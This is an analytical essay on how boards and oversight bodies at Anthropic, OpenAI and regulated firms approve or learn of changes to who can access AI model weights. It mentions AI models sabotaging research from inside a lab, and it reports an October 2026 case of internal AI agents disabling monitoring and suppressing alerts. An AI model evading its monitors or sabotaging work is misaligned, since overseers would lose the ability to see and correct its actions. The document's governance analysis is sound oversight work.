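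New York's Department of Financial Services goes into more detail in its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, which covers banks, insurers and other companies that need a licence under the state's financial laws. The department adopted a major revision in November 2023, and the last of the new requirements took effect in November 2025. The rule is a useful comparison because it assigns duties to different levels of a company, although an AI lab does not fall under it just because it builds models.

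| Level | Main duties under the New York rule |
|---|---|
| Board of directors or one of its committees | Understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, review management's reports regularly, and confirm that the security programme has enough resources |
| Either a senior officer or the board | Approve the written cybersecurity policies, which cover access controls, at least once a year |
| Chief information security officer | Report to the board in writing at least once a year, and promptly tell the board or a senior officer about significant incidents and changes to the programme |
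| The company, with no particular person named | Limit the number, powers and use of privileged accounts, review everyone's access at least once a year, and remove what people no longer need |
| Highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer | Sign an annual statement to the regulator about the company's compliance |

The annual report to the board has to cover the company's main cyber risks, its policies, any major incidents, how well the programme works and what management plans to do about serious weaknesses. It doesn't have to include the number of people with privileged access. A conscientious security chief might include it anyway, especially if it had risen sharply.

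The rule defines a privileged account as one that can add or change other accounts, or make a system more or less secure by changing its settings. This is close to the administrative rights described in earlier sections. The largest companies, known as Class A companies under the rule, must also monitor what people do with privileged access and arrange independent audits of their security programmes.

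Even so, a bank's board may never approve anything about access. The word "either" in the table means that a senior officer can approve the policies every year while the board only reads reports. If the invented lab were a bank, its yearly access review should reveal the 36 new approvers, provided the reviewers counted the power to approve requests as a kind of access. They might find the change up to a year late, and the rule would not require them to tell a director.

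The New York rule therefore sets a higher standard than Delaware law, but it does not give directors control of access. It requires them to understand cybersecurity and to hear about it from a named person every year. This would have been an improvement at SolarWinds, where the full board allegedly heard nothing about cybersecurity for 26 months.

### Disclosure in America, and the European code

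In July 2023, the SEC adopted Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the rules on what public companies must disclose. A company's annual report must describe how its board oversees cyber risk, name any committee responsible for it and explain how that committee learns about the risk. The report must also describe management's role, including which managers are responsible, what expertise they have and whether they report to the board.

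Item 106 requires a company to describe whatever arrangement exists, so a company whose board does very little can comply by saying so, though this may be embarrassing. Many companies write that a committee receives "regular" or "periodic" updates from the security chief. From this, investors can learn that a channel exists, but not whether anyone has used it to discuss who can change access rules. Private companies do not have to file these descriptions.

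The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for AI developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

Under the safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories should divide responsibility for those models' risks among several levels of the company. The chapter's term "management body" covers both the people who supervise a company and those who run it, because some European countries put them on separate boards. The management body in its supervisory function corresponds roughly to the outside directors of an American company.

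A signatory is presumed to have met this part of the Code if it does four things. It has a committee of the supervisory body, or another suitable independent body, oversee how the company manages these risks. It makes executives in charge of research or products responsible for the risks that their work creates. It assigns another executive, who is not responsible for that work, to support and monitor those executives. And it assigns somebody, such as the head of internal audit, to assure the supervisory body that the whole process is adequate.

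Under the Code, signatories should also limit access to the weights of unreleased models to the people and software that need it, require multi-factor authentication, and audit this access at least every six months. They can use other measures that achieve the same aim.

Those audits are twice as frequent as New York's access reviews, but the Code doesn't require anyone to show directors the results. A lab could meet the standard by having security staff check the list in January and July and giving the supervisory committee a general assurance that controls are adequate. Still, the Code comes closer than Delaware law or Item 106 to giving directors a source of information other than the managers they oversee.

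### Would approving access mean running the company?

If directors had to approve every engineer's request for access, a chief executive could rightly object that they were doing his job. They would also find it harder to criticise a bad decision they had made themselves.

Boards already keep some narrow decisions for themselves, and this isn't usually seen as running the company. These decisions are called reserved matters, and management can't take them without the board's prior approval. Executive pay is the most familiar example. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, independent directors generally set the chief executive's pay, even though a human resources department could work out a figure. Many boards also limit what management can spend without their approval. If the limit is $50 million, a company that makes 200,000 payments a year might bring ten of them to the board. The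 directors then control the kind of payment that could ruin the company without having to review the other 199,990.

American law also reserves some less obvious decisions for the board or its committees. Since 2002, the audit committee of a listed company has had to approve nearly all the work that the company's outside auditor does for it, including tax advice. Otherwise, managers could offer the auditor lucrative extra work in return for a gentle audit. The committee can let one independent member give the approval and tell the others at the next scheduled meeting. Delaware law encourages companies to get board approval for deals with their own executives. Under Section 144 of the Delaware Code, such a deal is much harder to challenge in court if well-informed directors with no interest in it have approved it.

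Boards keep these decisions because managers have a personal interest in them, or because a mistake would be very large and hard to reverse. Both reasons can apply to a change in who may approve access to a lab's most capable model, since an executive may benefit from a looser rule and a theft of weights can't be undone. Giving an engineer ordinary 24-hour access involves much less conflict of interest. For the invented lab, the comparison with pay and payments would justify asking directors about the change of 3 April but not the request of 3 March.

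Changes to access are harder to classify than payments. Everyone can tell whether a payment exceeds $50 million, but an infrastructure team may change hundreds of settings in a week, and it isn't always obvious which of them affect access to the weights. If managers decide which changes are important, they can call a change routine maintenance to avoid discussing it. A board could reduce this problem by basing its rules on things that are easy to count, such as the number of approvers or the number of approvals each request needs.

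Board approval need not take long. Under Section 141, directors can meet by telephone or approve something electronically without meeting, and a committee of one director can decide without waiting for anyone else. Urgent repairs would still need emergency access before approval, with a report to the directors afterwards.

It is less clear how much board approval would help. In December 2018, according to the complaint in the McDonald's case, the board's audit committee had to decide how to punish Fairhurst for pulling an employee onto his lap at a company party. McDonald's had a zero-tolerance policy on sexual harassment. The chief executive, a close friend of Fairhurst, recommended keeping him but taking away half of his target bonus for the year, and the committee agreed. The board fired Fairhurst less than a year later, apparently after he had done something similar.

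This was a narrow decision about one employee, Fairhurst. It went to directors because it was too sensitive to leave to the chief executive, who was his friend, but they approved what the chief executive proposed. A lab's directors could just as easily approve whatever access their chief executive asks for, particularly if he is the only person who explains it to them. But asking them at least puts the request on record. The shareholders who sued McDonald's could quote what the chief executive had told the committee about Fairhurst's earlier behaviour because there was a written record of it.

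## What do Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust see and approve?

Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's main safety policy, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive regular reports on the risks of its models. The policy doesn't require either body to approve access policies, changes to the access rules or grants of access. They learn about access mostly from reports that the chief executive has already approved.

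Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by 8 July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect.

### Most approvals belong to two people

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves most decisions to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on what its models can do, how it protects them and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. The board and the trust receive the report, the criticisms and the decision afterwards.

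Those criticisms may be the most useful part for a director. If an engineer writes that the security section is too optimistic, the directors should see her comment even if the chief executive disagrees with it.

A Risk Report needs approval from the board and the trust only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. For example, the board and the trust would have to sign off if the decision were based on the argument that a thief could do great harm with Anthropic's newest model, but a rival sells an equally capable one with weaker protections. If it were based instead on the argument that Anthropic's own access controls make theft unlikely, the two executives could approve the report alone. The policy doesn't specify who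 decides whether the comparison plays a "major" role, though the officer has general authority to interpret the policy's terms.

| Decision under version 3.4 | Who makes it | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the RSP | Chief executive and officer propose | Approves | Consulted |
| Approving an ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and officer | Informed afterwards | Informed afterwards |
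| Approving a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Chief executive and officer, with both bodies | Approves | Approves |
| Choosing outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Anthropic's management | Consulted | Approves |
| Handling staff reports of noncompliance | Anthropic's management | Updated every quarter | No stated role |
| Setting access policies and rules, granting access, using emergency access | Not specified | No stated role | No stated role |

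The trust gained some of these powers in April 2026. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), version 3.2 gave the trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also guaranteed the trust regular briefings on training, tests of what models can do, protections and risk analyses.

A trustee who doubted the security section could therefore have an outsider examine it. The outsider would see a nearly complete version of the report, but would be judging its reasoning, and the policy doesn't provide for a check of the access settings themselves. Reviewers also need expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is a different skill from auditing computer accounts. (Anthropic has separately agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.)

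Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the RSP, anonymously if they like. Management must update the board on these reports every quarter, whether or not it has found them to be true. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, the board must be told promptly. This could help the board learn of access problems, because a security engineer who saw something wrong would not have to persuade her manager to put it in a board paper.

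The reporting channel is weaker when the complaint is about the most senior executives. At least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the RSP has no matching provision for the chief executive and doesn't require the board member to be independent of management. Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, both sit on the board. Anthropic's separate policy on reporting and retaliation, updated in early 2026, offers additional channels.

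How well staff can use the channel also depends on what they know. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the full Risk Report. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to give the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. The company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, so 200 is under 4% of staff. Anthropic says some information is sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grows. That's sensible for security, but it means fewer people could notice errors in the report.

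### Would the directors hear about the 36 new approvers?

If the invented lab from earlier sections had adopted Anthropic's RSP, its head of security could issue an access policy in January without any director's approval. The board and the trust would probably read a short description of it in the next Risk Report, which has to cover security measures.

Suppose an administrator expands the list of people who can approve access to the weights from four to 40. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, once a Risk Report has described a protection, Anthropic commits to keep its practice in line with the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes", generally in a later report. But if the last report said only that a second employee must approve each request, the description would still be accurate with 40 approvers. Anthropic would then have to report the longer list only if management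 decided it was noteworthy.

Reducing the number of approvals from two to one, by contrast, would contradict the report, so the directors ought to hear about it. But Risk Reports can be six months apart, and each describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. A change made just after one report's cut-off date could therefore take about seven months to reach the board.

No director needs to hear about the engineer's 24-hour grant of emergency access in March. The RSP doesn't mention emergency access, so the board would learn that an engineer had used it only if someone reported it as a breach or management chose to bring it up.

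About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic has followed the RSP's main procedures, but it doesn't judge whether the results were good. For example, the firm could confirm that the chief executive sent the Risk Report to the board on time without asking how many people can change the approver list.

Anthropic's directors may hear much more than this in ordinary board meetings. The RSP sets only the minimum information they should receive, and the company doesn't intend it to cover everything. As a listed company, Anthropic will also have to describe its board's oversight of cyber risk in its annual reports.

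### How the detailed controls left the policy

The board's right to approve changes to the RSP is useful only to the extent that the RSP is specific. If the RSP said "two people must authorise any access to model weights", the board would have some control over access, because management couldn't drop the requirement without its approval. The board would have much less control if the RSP said only that "security must be adequate to the risk".

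Anthropic adopted more general wording in two places in version 2.0 of its RSP, from October 2024. It stopped listing specific technical and operational safeguards for its third security level and instead described the standard they had to meet. According to the RSP's changelog, this was to let the company adapt its safeguards more flexibly as it learned about the risks. It also dropped the idea that the board would approve tests of its models in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical.

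Anthropic published its detailed security plans alongside version 2.0, but labelled them non-binding. They were quite specific about weights:

- An employee who wanted access would need a hardware security key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval.
- Access would be temporary and cover as little as possible.
- Multi-party authorization and compulsory code review would remove "persistent, high-privilege access" to the weights.
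- Researchers would get tools that let them work without touching the weights directly.
- The security team would review changes to infrastructure, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders.

The plan also included an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by the company's leadership, to oversee the security programmes and periodically review whether they met the company's obligations. Anthropic said that many of the measures were already in place but didn't specify whether the council was one of them. The plan doesn't mention the board of directors or any duty of the council to report to it. Such a council could be a good place to discuss an increase from four approvers to 40, but it wouldn't be much of a check on the executives who sponsor it.

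Version 3.0 of the RSP, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Earlier versions defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, sets of protections that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic still uses the term for its existing protections, but it no longer lists the controls that future models will need because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue convincingly, such as that no thief could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with more concrete security goals, but it calls the roadmap's contents public goals rather than hard commitments. The board and the trust receive the roadmap, but the RSP doesn't require either body to approve it.

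Flexibility is useful because security tools change quickly, and directors who had to vote on each new kind of login device would soon stop reading the board papers. Anthropic had also found that exact rules produce trivial breaches. In its review of the RSP's first year, the failures it disclosed included finishing a round of tests three days late.

But management decides how to use that flexibility. If the RSP required two approvals for access to the weights, the board would have to vote to reduce that to one. Under the present wording, management could make the change and argue that better monitoring makes up for it. That argument might well be right, but the directors would hear it after the decision, in the next Risk Report.

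### The insiders that Anthropic excluded in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in the RSP, creating version 2.2. The amendment changed which attackers the ASL-3 Security Standard was supposed to stop. Eight days later, Anthropic applied that standard for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

The old text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning something like an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic counts anyone who has access to systems that process weights, or can request it, as a "sophisticated" insider, so the new text excluded many of the ordinary employees who work with the weights.

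Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two dangers the standard was meant to address. The first was that a model might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that they are more likely to get around the safeguards with a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals) than by stealing the model. Relatively few employees would be capable of stealing a model, so in its view they didn't significantly affect the risk. The second danger was a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic thought the main worry was that the model itself might sabotage the company's work from inside, which wouldn't require theft.

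The argument about weapons is reasonable if a thief sells one copy to one buyer, but weaker if the thief posts the weights online. Anyone with enough computers could then run the model without its safeguards, and the company couldn't fix that as it can fix a jailbreak. The risk of theft can also be large even if few employees could take the weights. If, to use invented figures, 100 employees could each take them and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 10%. The risk therefore depends on how far Anthropic can trust each of these employees as well as on how many there are.

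The argument about sabotage has a different weakness. An AI agent works through accounts and permissions much as an employee does, so controls that stop a determined employee from changing the access rules would also hinder a misbehaving agent. Anthropic may therefore have had less to gain from the exclusion than it thought.

Critics focused on the timing. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected within days that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. Anthropic describes the amendment as "a minor revision", and it published the change with its reasons. A company may also notice that a rule is too broad only when it is about to apply it. But nearly a year later, in its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that stopping such insiders would take more security than it had so far achieved. The critics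 therefore seem to be right that Anthropic could not have met the unamended standard in May 2025.

Anthropic kept controls on employees, such as two-party authorization, but the amendment changed what those controls had to be able to achieve.

When Anthropic made the amendment, the RSP's procedure for changes was the same as it is now. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the trust. The directors therefore presumably approved the amendment, but Anthropic hasn't published minutes or a record of the vote. Outsiders don't know whether the directors discussed the change or treated it as a technical correction, whether anyone told them how many employees the definition covered, or what the trustees thought.

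If the board followed the procedure, its directors decided which of the company's own staff its security had to be able to stop. That is a fairly detailed decision about access, so governing bodies don't always deal only with strategy and appointments. But approval doesn't show that the directors understood the decision. A director could easily have voted for a revised footnote without realising that it covered everyone who can ask for access to the weights.

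### Would the chief executive face the same limits?

Anthropic recommends that labs restrain insiders "up to and including the company's CEO" once AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. At that point, Anthropic says, developers should make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest levels of access couldn't use a model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require an internal usage policy, along with restrictions or monitoring to keep people from getting around it.

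Anthropic lists its recommendations to the industry separately from its own plans. It says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, because a developer that stopped to meet them might fall behind less careful ones. Its own plans include keeping the fuller records of insiders' activity mentioned earlier and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour. These records would help someone discover that a chief executive had misused a model, but they wouldn't prevent the misuse, and the RSP doesn't specify who would receive an alert about it.

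The recommendation could come closer to a commitment if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that meets the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment until it can make a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations. That argument would presumably have to cover the chief executive. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the RSP doesn't specify who makes that judgement.

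The competitive argument is a good reason not to promise an expensive pause. It is a weaker reason not to restrict the chief executive's own access, since he could give up the ability to run models unobserved without slowing the company's research much. The board could also ask for this limit without waiting for the rest of the industry. Under the RSP's procedure, though, the proposal would have to come from the chief executive and the officer.

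On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe and will stay under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but the promise is about how he will use his authority, whereas the recommendation on insiders is about what should happen if a chief executive can't be trusted.

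### Who chooses the directors

Directors who want to question a chief executive need to know that he can't easily replace them. When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it added to its arrangements for protecting directors in this way. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies publish before a listing. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion. On the same day, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asked who can say no when the company's commercial interests conflict with its safety commitments.

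Voting power at Anthropic is split among several classes of shares. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but gives it no vote on most other matters. Founder LLC, whose members are Amodei and six other co-founders, holds a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, however many other shares exist. Neither Class T nor Class F entitles its holder to any of the company's profits.

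The founders' share was a late addition. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the prospectus's seven drafts and found that the first had no such share, which left the trust as the main source of control. The share has no fixed expiry date.

Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. If the founders can't agree, the share is voted in proportion to everyone else's votes. This would matter more if a founder left, because the remaining six could split three to three.

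If a pension fund proposed that Anthropic report each year on how many people can change the rules on access to Claude's weights, four founders could defeat the proposal by 50.1% to 49.9%, even if every other shareholder supported it. The four include the chief executive and the president, who are among the insiders the report would cover.

The founders' share also elects the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has most of the power to elect directors.

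### Does the trust really have a majority?

The trust is the part of this structure that the founders' 50.1% doesn't directly control. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October 2026, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The trust doesn't run the company day to day. It can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but the directors it appoints could if they held a board majority and agreed.

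Anthropic designed the trust's power to grow over time. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. In April 2026, it announced that the trust had reached that majority by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the evidence before the listing, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

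*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from 7 October, listed seven board seats. Common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust was entitled to the other four seats, a majority of one, but had filled only three, with Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell. That left three directors on each side. Under the company's certificate of incorporation at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so he could have had the deciding vote if the board had split that way over a limit on his own access.

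The seventh seat matters because the trust needs all four of its seats for a majority of the seven-member board. If one is empty, or the trust can't fill it freely, the trust loses that majority. In his commentary on the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the trust elects most of the board "except one of those seats is trickier". If the trust had to share that choice with the founders, for instance, it could prevent them from choosing a director alone, but it would need their agreement to form a majority.

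Even a full majority only helps if the directors vote as the trust hopes. The trust can remove directors who disappoint it, but it first has to learn that something is wrong, and its briefings under the RSP come from the company. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Governance expertise may be enough for counting how many people can change an access rule. An economist or a foreign policy expert would find it harder to judge whether the head of security is right about a technical safeguard, and the right to call in an outside reviewer could help with that.

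### Ways to overrule the trust

People have argued for years about whether the trust has real power. The 2024 forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that shareholders could overrule the trust so easily that anyone who read the governing documents would dismiss it. According to a paper described in Fortune (2026), Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, but a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement.

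In a post, loops found nothing in the certificate of incorporation, as it stood in October 2026, that let anyone dissolve the trust without its consent. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public.

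Since the listing, the founders and employees have been able to overrule the trust if they act together, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain special matters. The number of these shares depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares employees have pledged to charity, so the votes are concentrated among staff who have made such pledges.

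This makes it harder for Amodei to get rid of the trust than if he controlled the company alone. He would need the support of other founders and a good part of the staff, many of whom joined Anthropic because they worry about AI risk. But founders and employees are also the people whose access the governing bodies are supposed to check. The staff would probably side with the trust in a dispute over one executive's secret use of a model, but they might well side with the founders in a dispute over whether tight access rules are slowing everyone's research.

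The trust should become more important as the founders leave. Once most of them have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it hard for outsiders to replace all the directors at once. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. But he expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world, so the founders would still be in control during the years that matter most for access.

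### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust appointed both, and neither works for the company, so the committee is about as independent of the chief executive as a board committee can be.

The committee's authority over access is much less clear. The RSP gives powers to the board as a whole and doesn't mention the committee, so it doesn't require the committee to approve a Risk Report, an access policy or a list of approvers. The words "safety and risk" in the committee's name could describe a group that receives a general briefing a few times a year, or one that can order tests of the access system and refuse changes to it. Narasimhan also runs a large drug company, so he has limited time to look for problems that nobody brings to him.

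Even without special powers, the two directors could help a worried employee. If the chief executive gave a security engineer an improper order, she could take it to a director, who doesn't report to him and can raise it with the rest of the board. She would need to know that she was allowed to approach the directors, and they would need a way to check her account without asking the chief executive's staff for the logs.

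## What do OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee see and approve?

OpenAI's nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can stop the company from releasing a model. The committee may also have the right to approve changes to who can reach the weights, but that depends on a contract OpenAI hasn't published. All of the committee's publicly known decisions concern releases, not changes to access.

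The promise of a contract came out of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object. Their conditions appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and, more briefly, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promised in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that "safety will be prioritized".

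Under both sets of conditions, the nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. It keeps these powers as long as it holds a special class of shares, called Class N, which only its own board can decide to give up. Anthropic's trust elects only a majority of its company's board, so OpenAI's nonprofit has more control on paper.

### How the committee got its powers

The SSC began in May 2024 as an advisory body, set up to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Matt Knight, the head of security. Directors on the committee could have asked Knight directly how many people could read the weights. But Knight would have been helping to oversee his own work, and the committee could hardly have acted as a check on Altman while he sat on it.

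Altman left the committee later that year. On 15 September 2024, the nonprofit's directors set out the committee's authority in a unanimous written consent, a resolution that directors sign instead of voting on at a meeting. The California agreement quotes one phrase from the consent.

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, an Associated Press interview (O'Brien, 2025), he said the 2025 agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. So the attorneys general mostly got OpenAI to promise to keep an existing committee, leave it in the nonprofit and put its rights in a contract. The committee had four members at the time, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.

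### Six matters that need written approval

Clause 7 of the California agreement lists what the PBC may not do without the nonprofit's prior written approval. It may not:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the statement of its mission
- agree to a sale of material assets or to certain deals that would count as a liquidation
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions
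- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares

These are reserved matters, like executive pay at an ordinary company. Nearly all protect the nonprofit's control of the PBC. None is about security, and the agreement never mentions model weights.

Two of the six could still affect access indirectly. If OpenAI sold its best model outright to another company, the weights would probably count as material assets, and the nonprofit would have to approve the sale. Giving a partner a licensed copy is harder to call a sale. Adding 36 people to those who can approve access, as in the invented lab, isn't a sale.

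The governance guidelines are a more promising way to give the nonprofit a firm veto over access rules. If the PBC's board agreed to add a rule that a director must approve any change to the approver list, the PBC couldn't drop that rule without the nonprofit's written consent. Adding it wouldn't require renegotiating anything with the two states. There is no public sign that anyone has proposed this.

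### Would clause 9 cover a change to access?

Any existing right to approve changes to access would come from clause 9. This clause lets the SSC keep the authority it received in September 2024, which includes overseeing and reviewing OpenAI's safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The nonprofit and the PBC must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over "PBC actions relating to safety and security as described above". That right must be consistent with the committee's practice before the restructuring.

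A wide reading relies on the words "actions relating to safety and security". Changing who can reach the weights is plainly such an action, since the weights are the main thing a lab's security protects. Kolter mentioned the security of model weights to O'Brien as one of the concerns ahead. On this reading, the administrator at the invented lab would have needed the committee's approval before adding the 36 approvers.

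On a narrow reading, "as described above" refers back to model development and deployment, so the committee approves only actions that are part of building or releasing a model. It might review a new model's test results and decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Permissions on the company's storage systems would be ordinary IT security, which management handles. The reference to earlier practice also supports this reading, because Kolter's example of the committee's powers was requesting "delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

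| Action | Wide reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new model | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Adding 36 people who can approve access to an unreleased model's weights | Needs approval | Unclear, since the model is still in development |
| Letting outside assessors examine an unreleased model's weights | Needs approval | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Loosening access to the weights of a model that OpenAI has retired | Needs approval | Doesn't need approval |
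| Giving one engineer access for 24 hours | Needs approval, if one takes the words literally | Doesn't need approval |

Taken literally, the wide reading would send every engineer's request to a committee of part-time directors. Nobody can have intended that, so the contract presumably has some threshold, such as a list of important actions. The narrow reading covers more than it first seems to, because a model that OpenAI hasn't released is still in development, and letting staff or AI agents use it is a kind of deployment. Someone could therefore accept the narrow reading and still think that the 36 new approvers needed the committee's approval.

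On either reading, the case for including such a change seems stronger for an unreleased model than for an old one. But if the committee had never looked at access rules before October 2025, management could argue that the committee has no right to approve them under the words "consistent with current practice".

The third row of the table resembles a real case. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive source code and model checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, if their work requires them. The agreement is therefore a decision about access to weights as well as a safety measure. ITPro attributes the decision only to OpenAI, so the article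 doesn't show which reading the company follows.

"Effective" is also ambiguous. It may mean that management has to ask before it acts, or only that the committee can block an action once it knows about it. If management had to ask, the new approver list at the invented lab would have had no effect until the directors agreed. Otherwise, it would have taken effect on 3 April and stayed in force until somebody told the committee. The lawyers may also have chosen the word because the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, which is a separate legal entity, and they wanted a contract with the same effect as an approval inside the PBC.

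The written consent of September 2024 and the contract between the nonprofit and the PBC would probably show most of what the board and committee see and approve. California's attorney general is entitled to the contract and any important amendments, so the state probably knows the answer, but the public doesn't. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish both documents. It points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision.

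There are few good reasons to keep the relevant clauses secret, since they wouldn't have to name anyone who can approve access. They may become public anyway if OpenAI goes public, because American companies that do so usually have to file any important contracts they have with major shareholders. In June 2026, OpenAI filed paperwork for a stock market listing, which it now plans for 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*.

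### What the committee hears

Directors can make little use of a right to approve changes they don't hear about. Under clause 10, the SSC's chair may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees. He also receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about AI safety and security.

Under these rights, management can't tell the company's directors something about security without also telling Kolter. But if nobody thought 36 new approvers were worth mentioning to the PBC's board, clause 10 would give Kolter no right to hear about them. He would have to ask about the approver list under the committee's general authority to oversee and review, and he would need some reason to do so.

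A more alarming example came in October 2026, when OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An agent that can switch off its own monitoring has something close to administrative rights, whether or not anyone intended that. This seems a clear case for telling the committee at once. But Clause 10 only guarantees Kolter a copy of what the PBC's directors receive, so it sets no deadline for telling anyone.

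### What the committee can demand

Clause 11 gives the SSC its strongest power, which doesn't depend on how one reads clause 9. The SSC can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. If the committee learned of the 36 new approvers, it could tell the company to go back to four before releasing its next model.

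The power to halt a release would work well on a company that wants to sell the model, but less well on a chief executive who kept a model for his own use, as in the scenarios from Apollo Research, because there would be no release to halt. The committee could still argue that it can demand measures for an internal model, since clause 11 isn't limited to models awaiting release. But the most drastic step the clause names is stopping a release. It doesn't mention stopping a training run or locking people out of the weights.

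Clause 8 requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that is roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. The same rule applies to SSC members. A director therefore can't defend a looser access rule by arguing that it will increase sales.

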